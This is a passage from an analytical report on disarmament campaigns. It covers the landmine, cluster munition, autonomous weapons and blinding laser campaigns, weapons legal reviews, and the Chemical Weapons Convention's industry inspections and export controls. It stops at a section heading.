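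### Why coalitions re-form

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain the overlap by the difficulty of starting a new coalition. Its members have to agree on a goal, learn to trust one another and set up a central office, but keeping the coalition going afterwards is fairly easy. Staff also build up specialised knowledge of UN procedure, the law of war and military data, which would lose much of its value if they moved to an unrelated subject. After a treaty is won, the easiest course is to find another problem that suits the same people and methods. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told the researchers that the landmine campaign was the "backbone" of her organisation's later work on weapons.

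If this is right, campaigns should start when experienced people become free, whether or not public outrage is at its peak. The campaign against small arms fits this prediction. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty publicised the role of these weapons in the 1994 Rwandan genocide, but other groups were busy with landmines, and a coalition formed only in October 1998. Oxfam, which helped start the later campaign for an arms trade treaty, recalls discussing with other organisations what the next priority should be. It also gives a less strategic reason for the campaign, which is that many grassroots groups already saw armed violence as the next big issue.

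The nuclear campaign may also have drawn on earlier experience. It began with conventional anti-war slogans and turned to humanitarian language in 2010, just as the cluster munition campaign was winding down and its members were starting to join. But the ICRC, Norway and Switzerland took up the humanitarian case against nuclear weapons in the same year, which would have given any nuclear campaign good reason to change its language.

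Spare capacity is a weaker explanation for the autonomous weapons campaign, because campaigns on nuclear and explosive weapons were already running when it began. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain its timing by rivalry instead. Organisations that join a campaign early can decide how it presents its issue and who else takes part, which gives them a reason to move quickly. This is plausible, but a theory that explains some launches by spare capacity and others by competition can fit almost any launch date, so the study is more convincing about who led the campaigns than about when they began.

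### Careers and a merger

Wareham carried experience from one campaign to the next. In 1996 and 1997 she worked at the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, where she helped Jody Williams coordinate the landmine campaign. She joined Human Rights Watch in 1998, then worked on cluster munitions and small arms at Oxfam in New Zealand from 2006 to 2008. She later returned to Human Rights Watch, where she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

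Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes brought their experience from earlier campaigns to Article 36, the organisation they founded in 2011. Nash had assisted New Zealand's disarmament ambassador during the landmine campaign and then coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition. Moyes had worked for the Mines Advisory Group, a clearance charity, and for Landmine Action, later renamed Action on Armed Violence. By 2009 he was writing about explosive weapons in towns but found little interest among his colleagues. At Article 36, he and Nash could take up any weapon they thought needed attention. The organisation soon ran the new explosive weapons network, with Laura Boillot, a former director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, as one of the coordinators.

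These people passed on a specific aim as well as general skills. Human Rights Watch, Landmine Action and the Mines Advisory Group at first opposed a ban on cluster munitions and wanted only a moratorium. John Borrie, then in the ICRC's arms unit, credits Moyes, Nash and the founder of the Mines Advisory Group with persuading the coalition's other leaders, in 2004 and 2005, to seek a total ban like the one on landmines. Borrie had come from New Zealand's mission to the UN and later became head of research at the UN's disarmament institute, so experience also moved between campaigners, governments and international bodies.

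The landmine and cluster munition coalitions merged in 2011, according to the timeline in *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman, 2018). They had shared most of their leaders for eight years, so the merger mainly formalised an existing partnership. The merger is good evidence that one campaign's organisation survived to serve another. However, the two weapons injure people in much the same way and leave similar work for clearance teams, so experience with one needed little adapting for the other.

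### Who decides which weapons get a campaign?

The political scientist Charli Carpenter puts more weight on gatekeepers, the best-connected organisations in a field. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), she compared landmines and blinding lasers, which campaigners had taken up, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which they had largely ignored. She traced the difference to the gatekeepers' choices. In disarmament the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, and other organisations tend to follow once these two commit to an issue. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues held focus groups with practitioners. When the participants judged particular issues, they talked mostly about the nature of the issue and relations between organisations, and less about the wider political situation.

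Depleted uranium is a by-product of uranium enrichment that armies use in shells to pierce tanks. A coalition has sought a ban since 2003, and the UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on the subject since 2007, but neither gatekeeper made it a priority. Carpenter, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, gives several reasons. The issue falls between health, the environment and arms control. Leading organisations prefer problems with personal testimony, statistics and a clear link between the weapon and the harm. There was plenty of testimony about cancers and birth defects, but researchers had done few large studies of exposed populations. In her network data, the coalition's members were also poorly connected to other disarmament campaigns and closer to nuclear and environmental groups.

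These reasons leave it unclear how much the gatekeepers' power mattered. An organisation that turns down a campaign because the scientific evidence is weak may be exercising good judgement, and better evidence might have persuaded it. In another Duck of Minerva post, Carpenter lists fuel-air explosives and weapons designed to cause pain among other neglected cases. These would need the same scrutiny before anyone could say that the gatekeepers' influence, rather than the merits of the case for campaigning, kept them off the agenda.

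Autonomous weapons offer a better test, because the issue went from being neglected to having a campaign within about two years. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, called for international rules in 2007 and co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with three other academics in 2009. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both declined to take up the issue at first because it seemed too much like science fiction. According to Carpenter, the issue gained attention when the ICRC's president discussed the weapons in a speech in September 2011, and gained more when Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012.

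Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen read the same events differently. They point out that the ICRC's president also mentioned the weapons' possible humanitarian advantages and did not ask for a ban. Wareham recalled that a planning memo on the subject circulated at Human Rights Watch for about a year "with no particular urgency". Article 36 publicly called for a ban in March 2012, and Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon afterwards. In their view, Article 36, a small new organisation, moved first, and the gatekeeper, Human Rights Watch, followed to avoid losing control of the issue.

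The order of events supports them, and Carpenter herself, in *Networks in Arms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), recognised Article 36 as the first international NGO to call for a ban. But the memo dates from October 2011, so Human Rights Watch was considering the issue five months before Article 36's announcement, and the coalition formed only after Human Rights Watch had begun to act. Moyes wanted to campaign on autonomous weapons in 2008 but could not persuade his employer, which suggests that even a well-connected individual needs an organisation. Experienced staff seem able to put an issue forward, but a gatekeeper's support makes a large campaign much more likely.

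Neither gatekeeper was essential to starting a campaign, however. The ICRC endorsed a landmine ban only in February 1994, more than a year after the campaign began. Amnesty and Oxfam set up the coalition for the Arms Trade Treaty without Human Rights Watch, which was wary of seeking strict limits on small arms transfers.

A gatekeeper's interest may not be enough to unite a campaign either. In *Targeting Drones*, Nylen (2021) examined 300 documents and interviewed 38 people to find out why opponents of armed drones never united behind one message. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty both worked on the subject, but some groups wanted a ban, while others wanted states to use drones lawfully. When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, the two large organisations hesitated to call the strike illegal, and the groups could not agree on a joint statement for more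 than a month. Nylen also found that smaller groups, including some in Pakistan, had influence because they could refuse to work with organisations whose approach they rejected. Drones are closely related to the weapons in the earlier campaigns, and the same organisations were available, so spillover could easily have happened, but it did not.

### When campaigns compete

Rivalry can also do damage. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen use the term "campaign pathologies" for cases in which organisations start a campaign before it has enough money or political support, or choose a message because it suits their own skills. This can produce several weak campaigns that draw effort away from other causes.

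Their evidence on money comes mainly from the campaigners. Boillot said in 2017 that running three weapons campaigns at once had "caused a scarcity of resources", and Wareham said that funding had been "dropping off". Boillot's organisation sat on the steering committee of the autonomous weapons campaign, but when the researchers asked about its priorities, she named explosive weapons and the nuclear ban.

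This evidence doesn't show how much each campaign lost to the others. Campaign managers usually want more money, and the study gives no budgets. According to Docherty and colleagues, participants in a 2018 workshop at Harvard blamed part of the shortage on changes of government in donor countries such as Norway. Two of the three competing campaigns, those on nuclear and explosive weapons, later won agreements. A clearer case of crowding out occurred in the 1990s, when the landmine campaign left little attention for small arms. Even then, the small arms campaign was only delayed, and it later benefited from organisations that the landmine campaign had brought into disarmament.

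There is stronger evidence that the campaign against autonomous weapons chose its message poorly. Sharkey's committee of academics wanted states to regulate these weapons, which would have meant detailed arguments about programming, degrees of autonomy and military procedure. The campaign's leaders chose instead to seek a pre-emptive ban on humanitarian grounds, an approach they knew from the landmine campaign. But they had no victims to present. Even now, the ICRC (2026) describes existing autonomous weapons as mostly aimed at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. By November 2018, 28 countries supported a ban, 26 of them associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, and many of these worried more about falling behind richer armies than about humanitarian law.

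Wareham suggested at the Harvard conference that new law was possible by the end of 2019, but governments have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty. It would be unfair to blame only the campaign's message, since the United States and Russia oppose binding rules and might have resisted regulation just as firmly. The campaigners have also adjusted. Human Rights Watch (2022) asked for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations, though it wanted states to negotiate them outside the CCW, as they had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

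### Would these skills help with civilian technology?

These campaigners mostly pass on what they know about treaties and the people weapons injure, including how to document casualties, brief diplomats, draft a prohibition and secure help for survivors. The Harvard workshop brought together about 25 experts, including the heads of seven campaigns. Their proposals for shared work included a database of officials, information on how countries ratify treaties, and training for new diplomats, but nothing on product standards, commercial licensing or laboratory safety. Wareham described an even narrower scope when she told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, "We don't do arms control."

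The campaigners have less experience of dealing with industry, partly because landmine manufacturers put up little resistance. When the arms trade coalition faced hostile companies, it had to learn tactics from campaigners outside disarmament. Campaigners have since pressed banks and pension funds to stop investing in weapons makers, and some technology companies have supported limits on autonomous weapons. Asking a bank to stop investing in a cluster bomb manufacturer is still very different from agreeing safety rules with a company whose product has millions of lawful users.

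Technical knowledge also tended to come from outside the earlier campaigns. Academics warned about autonomous weapons, and in 2015 AI researchers called for a ban in an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Veterans of the landmine campaign could help a campaign for rules on civilian technology build a coalition and lobby ministries, but it would need other people to write a technical standard or design an inspection.

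The campaign against depleted uranium was the most promising exception, because it brought skills from weapons campaigns into environmental policy, although only the part that deals with war. Norwegian funding from 2009 allowed its campaigners to attend meetings on cluster munitions and other weapons, where they learned UN procedure and made allies. Doug Weir, who coordinated the coalition, said that access to PAX's network "has made a big difference". He and his allies then widened their subject from one kind of ammunition to "toxic remnants of war", meaning all the pollution left by wars and military activity. They raised it at the UN Environment Assembly as well as at disarmament meetings, and in 2016 and 2017 the assembly passed resolutions on the environmental damage of conflict.

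Organisations might also connect separate fields without their staff changing jobs. *Super-Networks Shaping International Agreements* (Schapper and Dee 2024) describes networks that link campaigns across policy areas, using climate change and nuclear weapons as examples. Carpenter observes in another Duck of Minerva post that disarmament coalitions bring together human rights, development, environmental and relief organisations. Amnesty or Oxfam could in principle apply what it learned about weapons treaties to other technology, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen note that a large organisation usually takes part in a campaign through a few specialists, and their colleagues in other departments may learn little from it.

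The six campaigns in the study were all about weapons, so it would have missed any landmine campaigner who went on to work on data protection or laboratory safety. To find out whether there are such people, a researcher would have to start with the landmine campaign's staff and trace where each of them worked next, including jobs unrelated to disarmament.

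## Did the ban on blinding lasers lead to wider rules for new weapons?

Governments banned landmines and cluster munitions only after these weapons had injured many thousands of people. The members of the CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995, when the weapons were still approaching mass production, so this ban is the best case for studying whether governments can learn to regulate a technology in advance. An attempt to write a general medical test for unacceptable weapons followed the ban. Governments rejected the test, but it drew their attention to an older duty to check whether each new weapon is legal.

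### From science fiction to a treaty

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, a few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the subject at the UN that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

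The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists and eye doctors studied the injuries, and surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. The comparison mattered because opponents of a ban, including US Army lawyers, argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one. The experts disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but most wanted a new CCW protocol.

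The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came when governments were preparing the CCW's review conference on mines. Most governments worried that lasers would distract from mines, and Sweden had to press hard to keep the agenda open to other topics. But the landmine campaign also helped, because the European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all endorsed a laser ban while they were discussing landmines. Sweden had also proposed a protocol on naval mines, and Switzerland had proposed one on small-calibre bullets, but neither received much attention and the ICRC decided to give lasers priority. This looks like a small case of crowding out, although both proposals might have failed anyway.

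By January 1995, 25 states supported a protocol and only the United States openly opposed one. Two products then made the threat harder to dismiss. At an arms fair that spring, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was also about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July.

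Perry changed the US position on 1 September, when he prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and announced support for a treaty. The review conference opened in Vienna three weeks later. It set aside four half-days for lasers and adopted Protocol IV on 13 October, while its talks on landmines broke down. The Pentagon had ordered the Army on 5 October to stop the Laser Countermeasure System, so political pressure ended that programme before the treaty was adopted.

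### What the protocol leaves out

Article 1 of the protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC therefore insisted on wording that covers a laser even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. The protocol defines blindness as irreversible loss of sight to below 20/200, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist warned delegates that this scale suited cataracts better than laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. The delegates kept it because they had no other internationally recognised measure.

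The ICRC had wanted a rule against blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, but several governments would accept only a ban on a type of weapon. Britain and the United States also feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder would face war crimes charges. Article 2 therefore requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use other lasers, and Article 3 exempts blinding that is incidental to legitimate military use. Ten states wanted to forbid production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections.

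These choices left most military lasers lawful:

- **Range-finders and target designators** measure distances and guide weapons. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, notes that many operate at wavelengths that reach the retina, so a lawful laser can cause the same injury as a banned one.
- **Dazzlers** are meant to blind people temporarily. But a beam that dazzles at one distance can blind permanently at a shorter one.
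- **Anti-sensor lasers** damage cameras and other optical equipment. If a soldier aims one at a person using binoculars, the beam passes through the glass and destroys the eye. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could call this injury incidental.
- **High-energy lasers** burn through drones, missiles or boats, and their designers do not intend them to blind anyone.

American military lawyers helped keep the ban narrow. *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, credits the United States with defeating a "complete ban on lasers" by stressing their use in range-finding and targeting. The article overstates what was proposed, since the Swedish and ICRC proposals concerned only attacks on eyesight. In November 1995 Parks, an Army lawyer, argued that the new protocol prohibited only mass blinding. Defense Secretary William Perry rejected that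 reading in May 1996 and confirmed that the ban also protected individual soldiers.

Armed forces have since widely used the lasers that the protocol permits. American troops used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq from 2006. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a military-grade laser, and in November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship of pointing lasers at its pilots. The US Navy has put a high-energy laser on the destroyer *Preble*. In December 2025 Israel's armed forces received their first operational Iron Beam, a laser for shooting down rockets and drones.

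No government has admitted to fielding a laser built to blind people permanently, and more than 100 states have joined the protocol, including China and the United States. The ban therefore seems to have worked for blinding lasers, but it has not led to rules for other lasers. In 1995 the members said they might later consider banning production and stockpiling, but they have not done so. The protocol also does little about policing. Peters reports that an agreement between the US defence and justice departments gave police a way to obtain military laser technology.

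### A medical test for every weapon

The ICRC's SIrUS Project, named after the legal rule against "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", was the clearest attempt to move from banning particular weapons to a general rule. It began with a meeting of medical and legal experts in Montreux in March 1996. Coupland (1998), an ICRC surgeon, explains the reasoning behind it in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*. He objected that earlier treaties, including the laser protocol, had prohibited a technology instead of its effect on the human body. Designers could get round such treaties. The 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which splay open on impact, did not stop them from making faster bullets that could cause equally large wounds.

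Coupland's group started from the injuries that ordinary bullets, bombs and shells cause, using military medical publications and ICRC records on 26,636 wounded people. It then proposed four criteria, any one of which would mark a weapon as causing superfluous injury.

| Criterion | What ordinary weapons do | Weapons that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | Injure without targeting a particular part of the body | Chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, mines set off by a footstep |
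| Death of more than 25% of victims in the field or 5% in hospital | Hospital deaths of 4.0% from fragments and 4.6% from bullets | Exploding bullets, burning weapons, mines set off by a footstep |
| Grade 3 wounds, the largest on the Red Cross scale | 8.3% of fragment wounds and 9.9% of bullet wounds | Exploding bullets, dum-dum bullets, mines set off by a footstep |
| Effects with no well-recognised and proven treatment | Wounds that surgeons know how to treat | Blinding lasers, possibly chemical and biological weapons |

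The figures for hospital deaths came from patients who arrived within a day of injury. Those with burns died far more often than the rest, at 18.6 per cent, but there were only 102 of them.

The criteria matched the weapons that states had already banned. This match was meant to show that the criteria worked, but it partly reflects which weapons were counted as ordinary. Coupland left out mines set off by a footstep, although armies had used them widely. Criteria that treat bullet wounds as normal will also rarely provide grounds for banning a bullet. Coupland replied that the aim was to separate unusual effects from familiar ones, without declaring any weapon acceptable.

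The World Medical Association backed the criteria in 1998, and thirteen national associations had endorsed them by April 1999. Governments were less receptive when the ICRC brought together experts from 20 states in Switzerland in January 2001. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, reports that some criticised the data behind the wound scale, but that a legal objection caused more concern: suffering is unnecessary only in relation to a military purpose, so medical effects alone provide "only half the equation". McClelland had to make such judgements in practice when reviewing new equipment for the British Army.

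Coupland had run into the same problem with anti-tank weapons. A weapon powerful enough to destroy a tank often kills the crew, so it can exceed the limits on deaths. He exempted such weapons because armies needed them, thereby conceding that injury figures alone cannot settle the question. By 1999 the ICRC had revised its proposal to ask governments to weigh a weapon's effects against its military usefulness, but this did not persuade them. *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) reports that the experts did not broadly accept the project's specific proposals. States never adopted the four criteria. Governments had now twice resisted a rule based on injuries, first for lasers and then for weapons in general.

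### The legal reviews that remained

The experts at the 2001 meeting did agree on the importance of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some governments had wanted an international body to make these decisions, but the treaty leaves each state to decide for itself.

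SIrUS probably encouraged legal reviews of new weapons. McClelland criticises the project but credits it with reviving interest in these reviews. The 2001 meeting also led to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, published in 2006 after experts from ten governments had commented on drafts. The guide supports a commitment by states to "rigorous and multidisciplinary review". It keeps some of the project's medical approach by advising states to consult doctors as well as lawyers and engineers.

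The laser campaign is a less convincing cause. Sweden set up its review board in 1974, after the Vietnam War had raised concerns about several weapons and twelve years before Sweden proposed action on lasers. The country's long-standing interest in weapons law can explain both the board and the proposal. A legal review also did not stop the American laser. Army lawyers examined the Laser Countermeasure System in September 1994 and did not rule out its use to blind people. The Pentagon cancelled it a year later under political pressure.

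Few states are known to review the legality of new weapons. By 2006, nine had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a procedure for doing so. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, later counted at least twenty, including Israel and the United States, which have not joined Additional Protocol I. The protocol had 174 members at the time, so only about a tenth of the states bound by Article 36 were known to comply. Some of the increase may reflect greater openness, since Russia, Italy, Finland and Israel described their practice during CCW talks on autonomous weapons. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, repeats a 2019 estimate of fewer than twenty and doubts that the duty binds states outside the treaty. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to.

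Reviews can still reach further than a ban on one weapon. McClelland considered whether they should cover communications systems that analyse targets, which are similar to today's decision-support systems. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) recommends that governments avoid narrow arguments about what counts as a weapon and ask whether international law regulates what a system does. If enough states did this because of the laser ban or SIrUS, it would be spillover to military technology as a whole. But one state's findings do not bind another, governments rarely publish them, and the duty to conduct reviews does not cover civilian products.

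Reviews may even reduce the pressure for new treaties, because a government that opposes a ban can argue that its review procedure makes the ban unnecessary. Jevglevskaja, who attended CCW talks in 2019, observed that delegates referred to Article 36 so often that a newcomer might think most of their governments complied with it. Israel has called reviews the "best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare.

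### A precedent for banning weapons in advance?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have relied heavily on the laser ban. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to CCW delegates, argues that the ban shows governments can prohibit a weapon before armies deploy it. According to Human Rights Watch, both weapons offend public conscience, threaten civilians and could spread to repressive governments and armed groups. It also argues that existing law on both leaves room for dispute, which a specific ban would resolve without affecting legitimate technology. Human Rights Watch accepts that the two weapons differ, but thinks the case for acting early is stronger for autonomous weapons because they are revolutionary.

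Good evidence supports the argument about proliferation. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting warned that rich countries would keep their advantage in lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. When the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser, it spoke of a chance to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon. Military powers may give up an advantage if they expect their opponents to get the same weapon soon.

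Blinding lasers appear to have existed before they were banned. Doswald-Beck records that Britain put one on warships in the early 1980s, and Norinco was marketing another before the ban. Human Rights Watch writes that such lasers "have never been produced", but Peters more cautiously describes the ban as coming before large-scale deployment. Most governments ignored the subject while it seemed hypothetical, and took it seriously once they could see a sales leaflet. The precedent is therefore better evidence for acting early in a weapon's life than for acting before the weapon exists.

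Sceptics reply that lasers were an easy case because they had little military value and were simple to define. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer also draw this contrast in their comparison of disarmament campaigns. Both points need qualifying, since American military studies had called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers" and the Vienna delegates argued over both "specifically" and "blindness". But the United States could give up lasers designed to blind and keep the range-finders and target designators that Perry called vital. Autonomous weapons are harder to separate in this way because the autonomy that campaigners want to restrict also makes the weapons attractive to armies. Armies have more reason to want them if they are as revolutionary as Human Rights Watch believes.

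The memorandum urged CCW members to agree in December 2016 to negotiate a ban and to finish within one or two years. The protocol on lasers had taken nine years from the first proposal by Sweden and Switzerland. The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted thirteen years and still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

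## Did the chemical weapons ban build controls on civilian industry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 reaches much further into civilian industry than the bans on lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. International inspectors visit about 200 chemical plants a year, and most of the companies that own them have never made a weapon. The convention requires these visits, so they are not spillover. But it also gave governments a working example of international checks on a dual-use industry, along with lists of chemicals, trained officials and industry contacts that later rules could use.

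### A ban that depends on purpose

Under the general purpose criterion, toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, are chemical weapons unless they are held for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit it. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, for example, but the chlorine cylinders that Syrian government helicopters dropped on towns were chemical weapons.

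A suspected poisoning put the criterion to use in 2026. That February, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a Central and South American frog, and chemists have also made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. It is on none of the convention's lists. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains why that makes no difference: using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity makes it a chemical weapon, whether it came from a frog or a flask. (OPCW stands for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.)

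Inspectors cannot use a definition based on purpose to decide which factories to visit, however, so the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules. These sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for peaceful purposes. A fourth category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons ingredients. The schedules determine what companies must report but do not change what is banned. They can also become outdated. Governments first expanded them in 2019, after attackers in Salisbury, England, had used an unlisted nerve agent.

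| Category | Examples | Companies report above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Mustard gas, sarin, ricin | 100 grams, for research and medical laboratories | Same | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne for most precursors, less for some chemicals | 10 tonnes for most precursors | 229 | 42 |
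| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

The site and inspection counts come from the annual report for 2024 by the OPCW (2025).

### From the factory to the foreign buyer

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and textile dyes. It is also a direct precursor of mustard gas, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 2.

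A British company that uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year has to tell the government. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, officials then send the OPCW figures for the past year within 90 days of its end, and a forecast for the coming year at least 60 days before it starts. If the company uses more than ten tonnes, inspectors may visit with at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. They compare the plant's records and stocks with its declaration, look for signs that thiodiglycol has gone missing, and check that nobody is making mustard gas or any other Schedule 1 chemical.

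Since 2000, the convention has barred its members from selling thiodiglycol to the few states outside it, such as Egypt and North Korea, except in weak mixtures and consumer goods. When the chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing governments both report the trade, but their figures often disagree. For 2023, members reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals that were large enough to declare, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70 per cent. Many probably have innocent causes, such as a ship that left in December and arrived in January, but having so many makes a real diversion hard to identify.

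### How much the inspectors see

The OPCW has roughly 500 staff. Its budget is €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and €82.0 million for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). This was the first budget that members had agreed by consensus since 2018 (German Permanent Representation to the OPCW, 2025).

Inspectors made 241 industry visits a year before the pandemic, 80 in 2021, and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. Members approved 210 for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027, which India and the United Kingdom had both requested. In March 2026, however, the OPCW's director-general warned that rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the organisation from completing even the 210.

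At the 2024 rate, a Schedule 2 plant can expect inspectors about once every five or six years, and a plant in the large fourth category about once every 32 years. Inspectors took and analysed samples on only six visits that year. They recorded no uncertainties about compliance, though 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for fuller declarations. These results are consistent with an industry that complies, but also with checks too light to catch careful cheating. The regime's most visible result is that governments now have better information about who makes which chemicals.

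### Why the chemical industry agreed

The main trade associations supported the convention, even though inspections would interrupt work and might reveal trade secrets through production records. By the 1980s they were advising the governments negotiating it. The most active was the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented large American producers. European, Japanese and Canadian associations also sent experts to meet the diplomats in Geneva. At a meeting Australia held in Canberra in September 1989 with officials from more than 60 countries, industry representatives publicly backed a ban and offered to help design it. Several governments also held trial inspections at working plants, which showed managers what a visit would involve.

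The industry's reputation was one motive. Its products had become linked with Agent Orange, the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India that killed thousands of people, and Iraq's gas attacks. Companies also had little to lose commercially, because Schedule 1 chemicals have hardly any market and most small users of the other scheduled chemicals fall below the thresholds. Intrusive inspection was likely to come anyway. In 1984 the United States had proposed a treaty with inspections at very short notice, so companies had reason to help shape the rules rather than leave them to others.

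Chemical industry associations influenced the convention's rules. The convention has an annex on confidentiality, and inspectors check a plant against its declaration but have no general right to search its files. The associations then helped to get the treaty ratified. During the US Senate debate in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, because members would restrict trade with it. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

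This history gives some support to the view that a weapons ban can lead to civilian controls. Companies that might have fought an environmental inspectorate accepted one meant to keep their products out of weapons, but they did so partly because its purpose was so narrow. The associations agreed to prove that they were not making nerve gas, and this did not commit them to inspections for any other reason. The OPCW still regularly consults two international industry associations, and their joint meeting in 2024 covered cybersecurity and chemical safety as well as the convention.

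### The export controls came first

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies, often legally. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did not cover this trade. One supplier, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol. A court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes.

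Several governments introduced export licences for such chemicals, but their lists differed, and a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia therefore invited 15 governments to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985. This became the Australia Group, which grew to 43 participants, including the European Union, when India joined in 2018. The group has no treaty. Its members agree on common lists by consensus, put them into their own law and tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that no other member approves the same sale without consulting the one that refused it.

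Thiodiglycol is the first entry on the group's list of precursors, which now has more than 80. Some of the others, such as potassium fluoride, are ordinary industrial chemicals that the convention's schedules leave out. The controls also extend beyond chemicals:

- **Equipment** includes reactors, pumps and valves made of materials that withstand highly corrosive substances. A maker of pesticides or medicines may need the same parts.
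- **Knowledge** includes drawings, training and technical help for developing, making or using a listed item. Since 2002 the group has also covered transfers by email or telephone. Basic research and anything already in the public domain are exempt.
- **Software** comes under control only where the lists specify it, and programs that anyone can buy or download are generally exempt.

Members also agreed in 2002 to require a licence to export unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer may want them for weapons. This applies the reasoning of the general purpose criterion to trade.

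These are real controls on civilian commerce, but the 1993 convention cannot have caused them, since the group began eight years earlier. The older norm against poison gas is a more likely cause. Governments were embarrassed that their companies had helped Iraq to break it, and the 1925 ban was too narrow to give them a rule to enforce. A rival explanation is that suppliers had a security interest in keeping dangerous technology to themselves, and already had a model in the export controls that nuclear suppliers had coordinated since the 1970s.

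Developing countries have long objected to these export controls. The convention promises its members the fullest possible exchange of chemicals and equipment for peaceful purposes, and Iran, among others, has argued that a group of suppliers should not restrict trade between countries that have all renounced chemical weapons. In 1992 the members of the Australia Group agreed to review their controls once the convention was working, with the aim of lifting them for states that fully complied. They kept the controls and later expanded them. They argue that joining the treaty does not guarantee compliance, and the case of Syria, which joined in 2013 but hid part of its programme, supports their argument.

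Licensing depends on what the exporter and buyer tell officials. In January 2012 Britain approved sales of potassium fluoride and sodium fluoride to a Syrian company that said it needed them for finishing aluminium. The government revoked the licences that July when new EU sanctions took effect, before any of the chemicals had left the country.

### From a suppliers' club to every country

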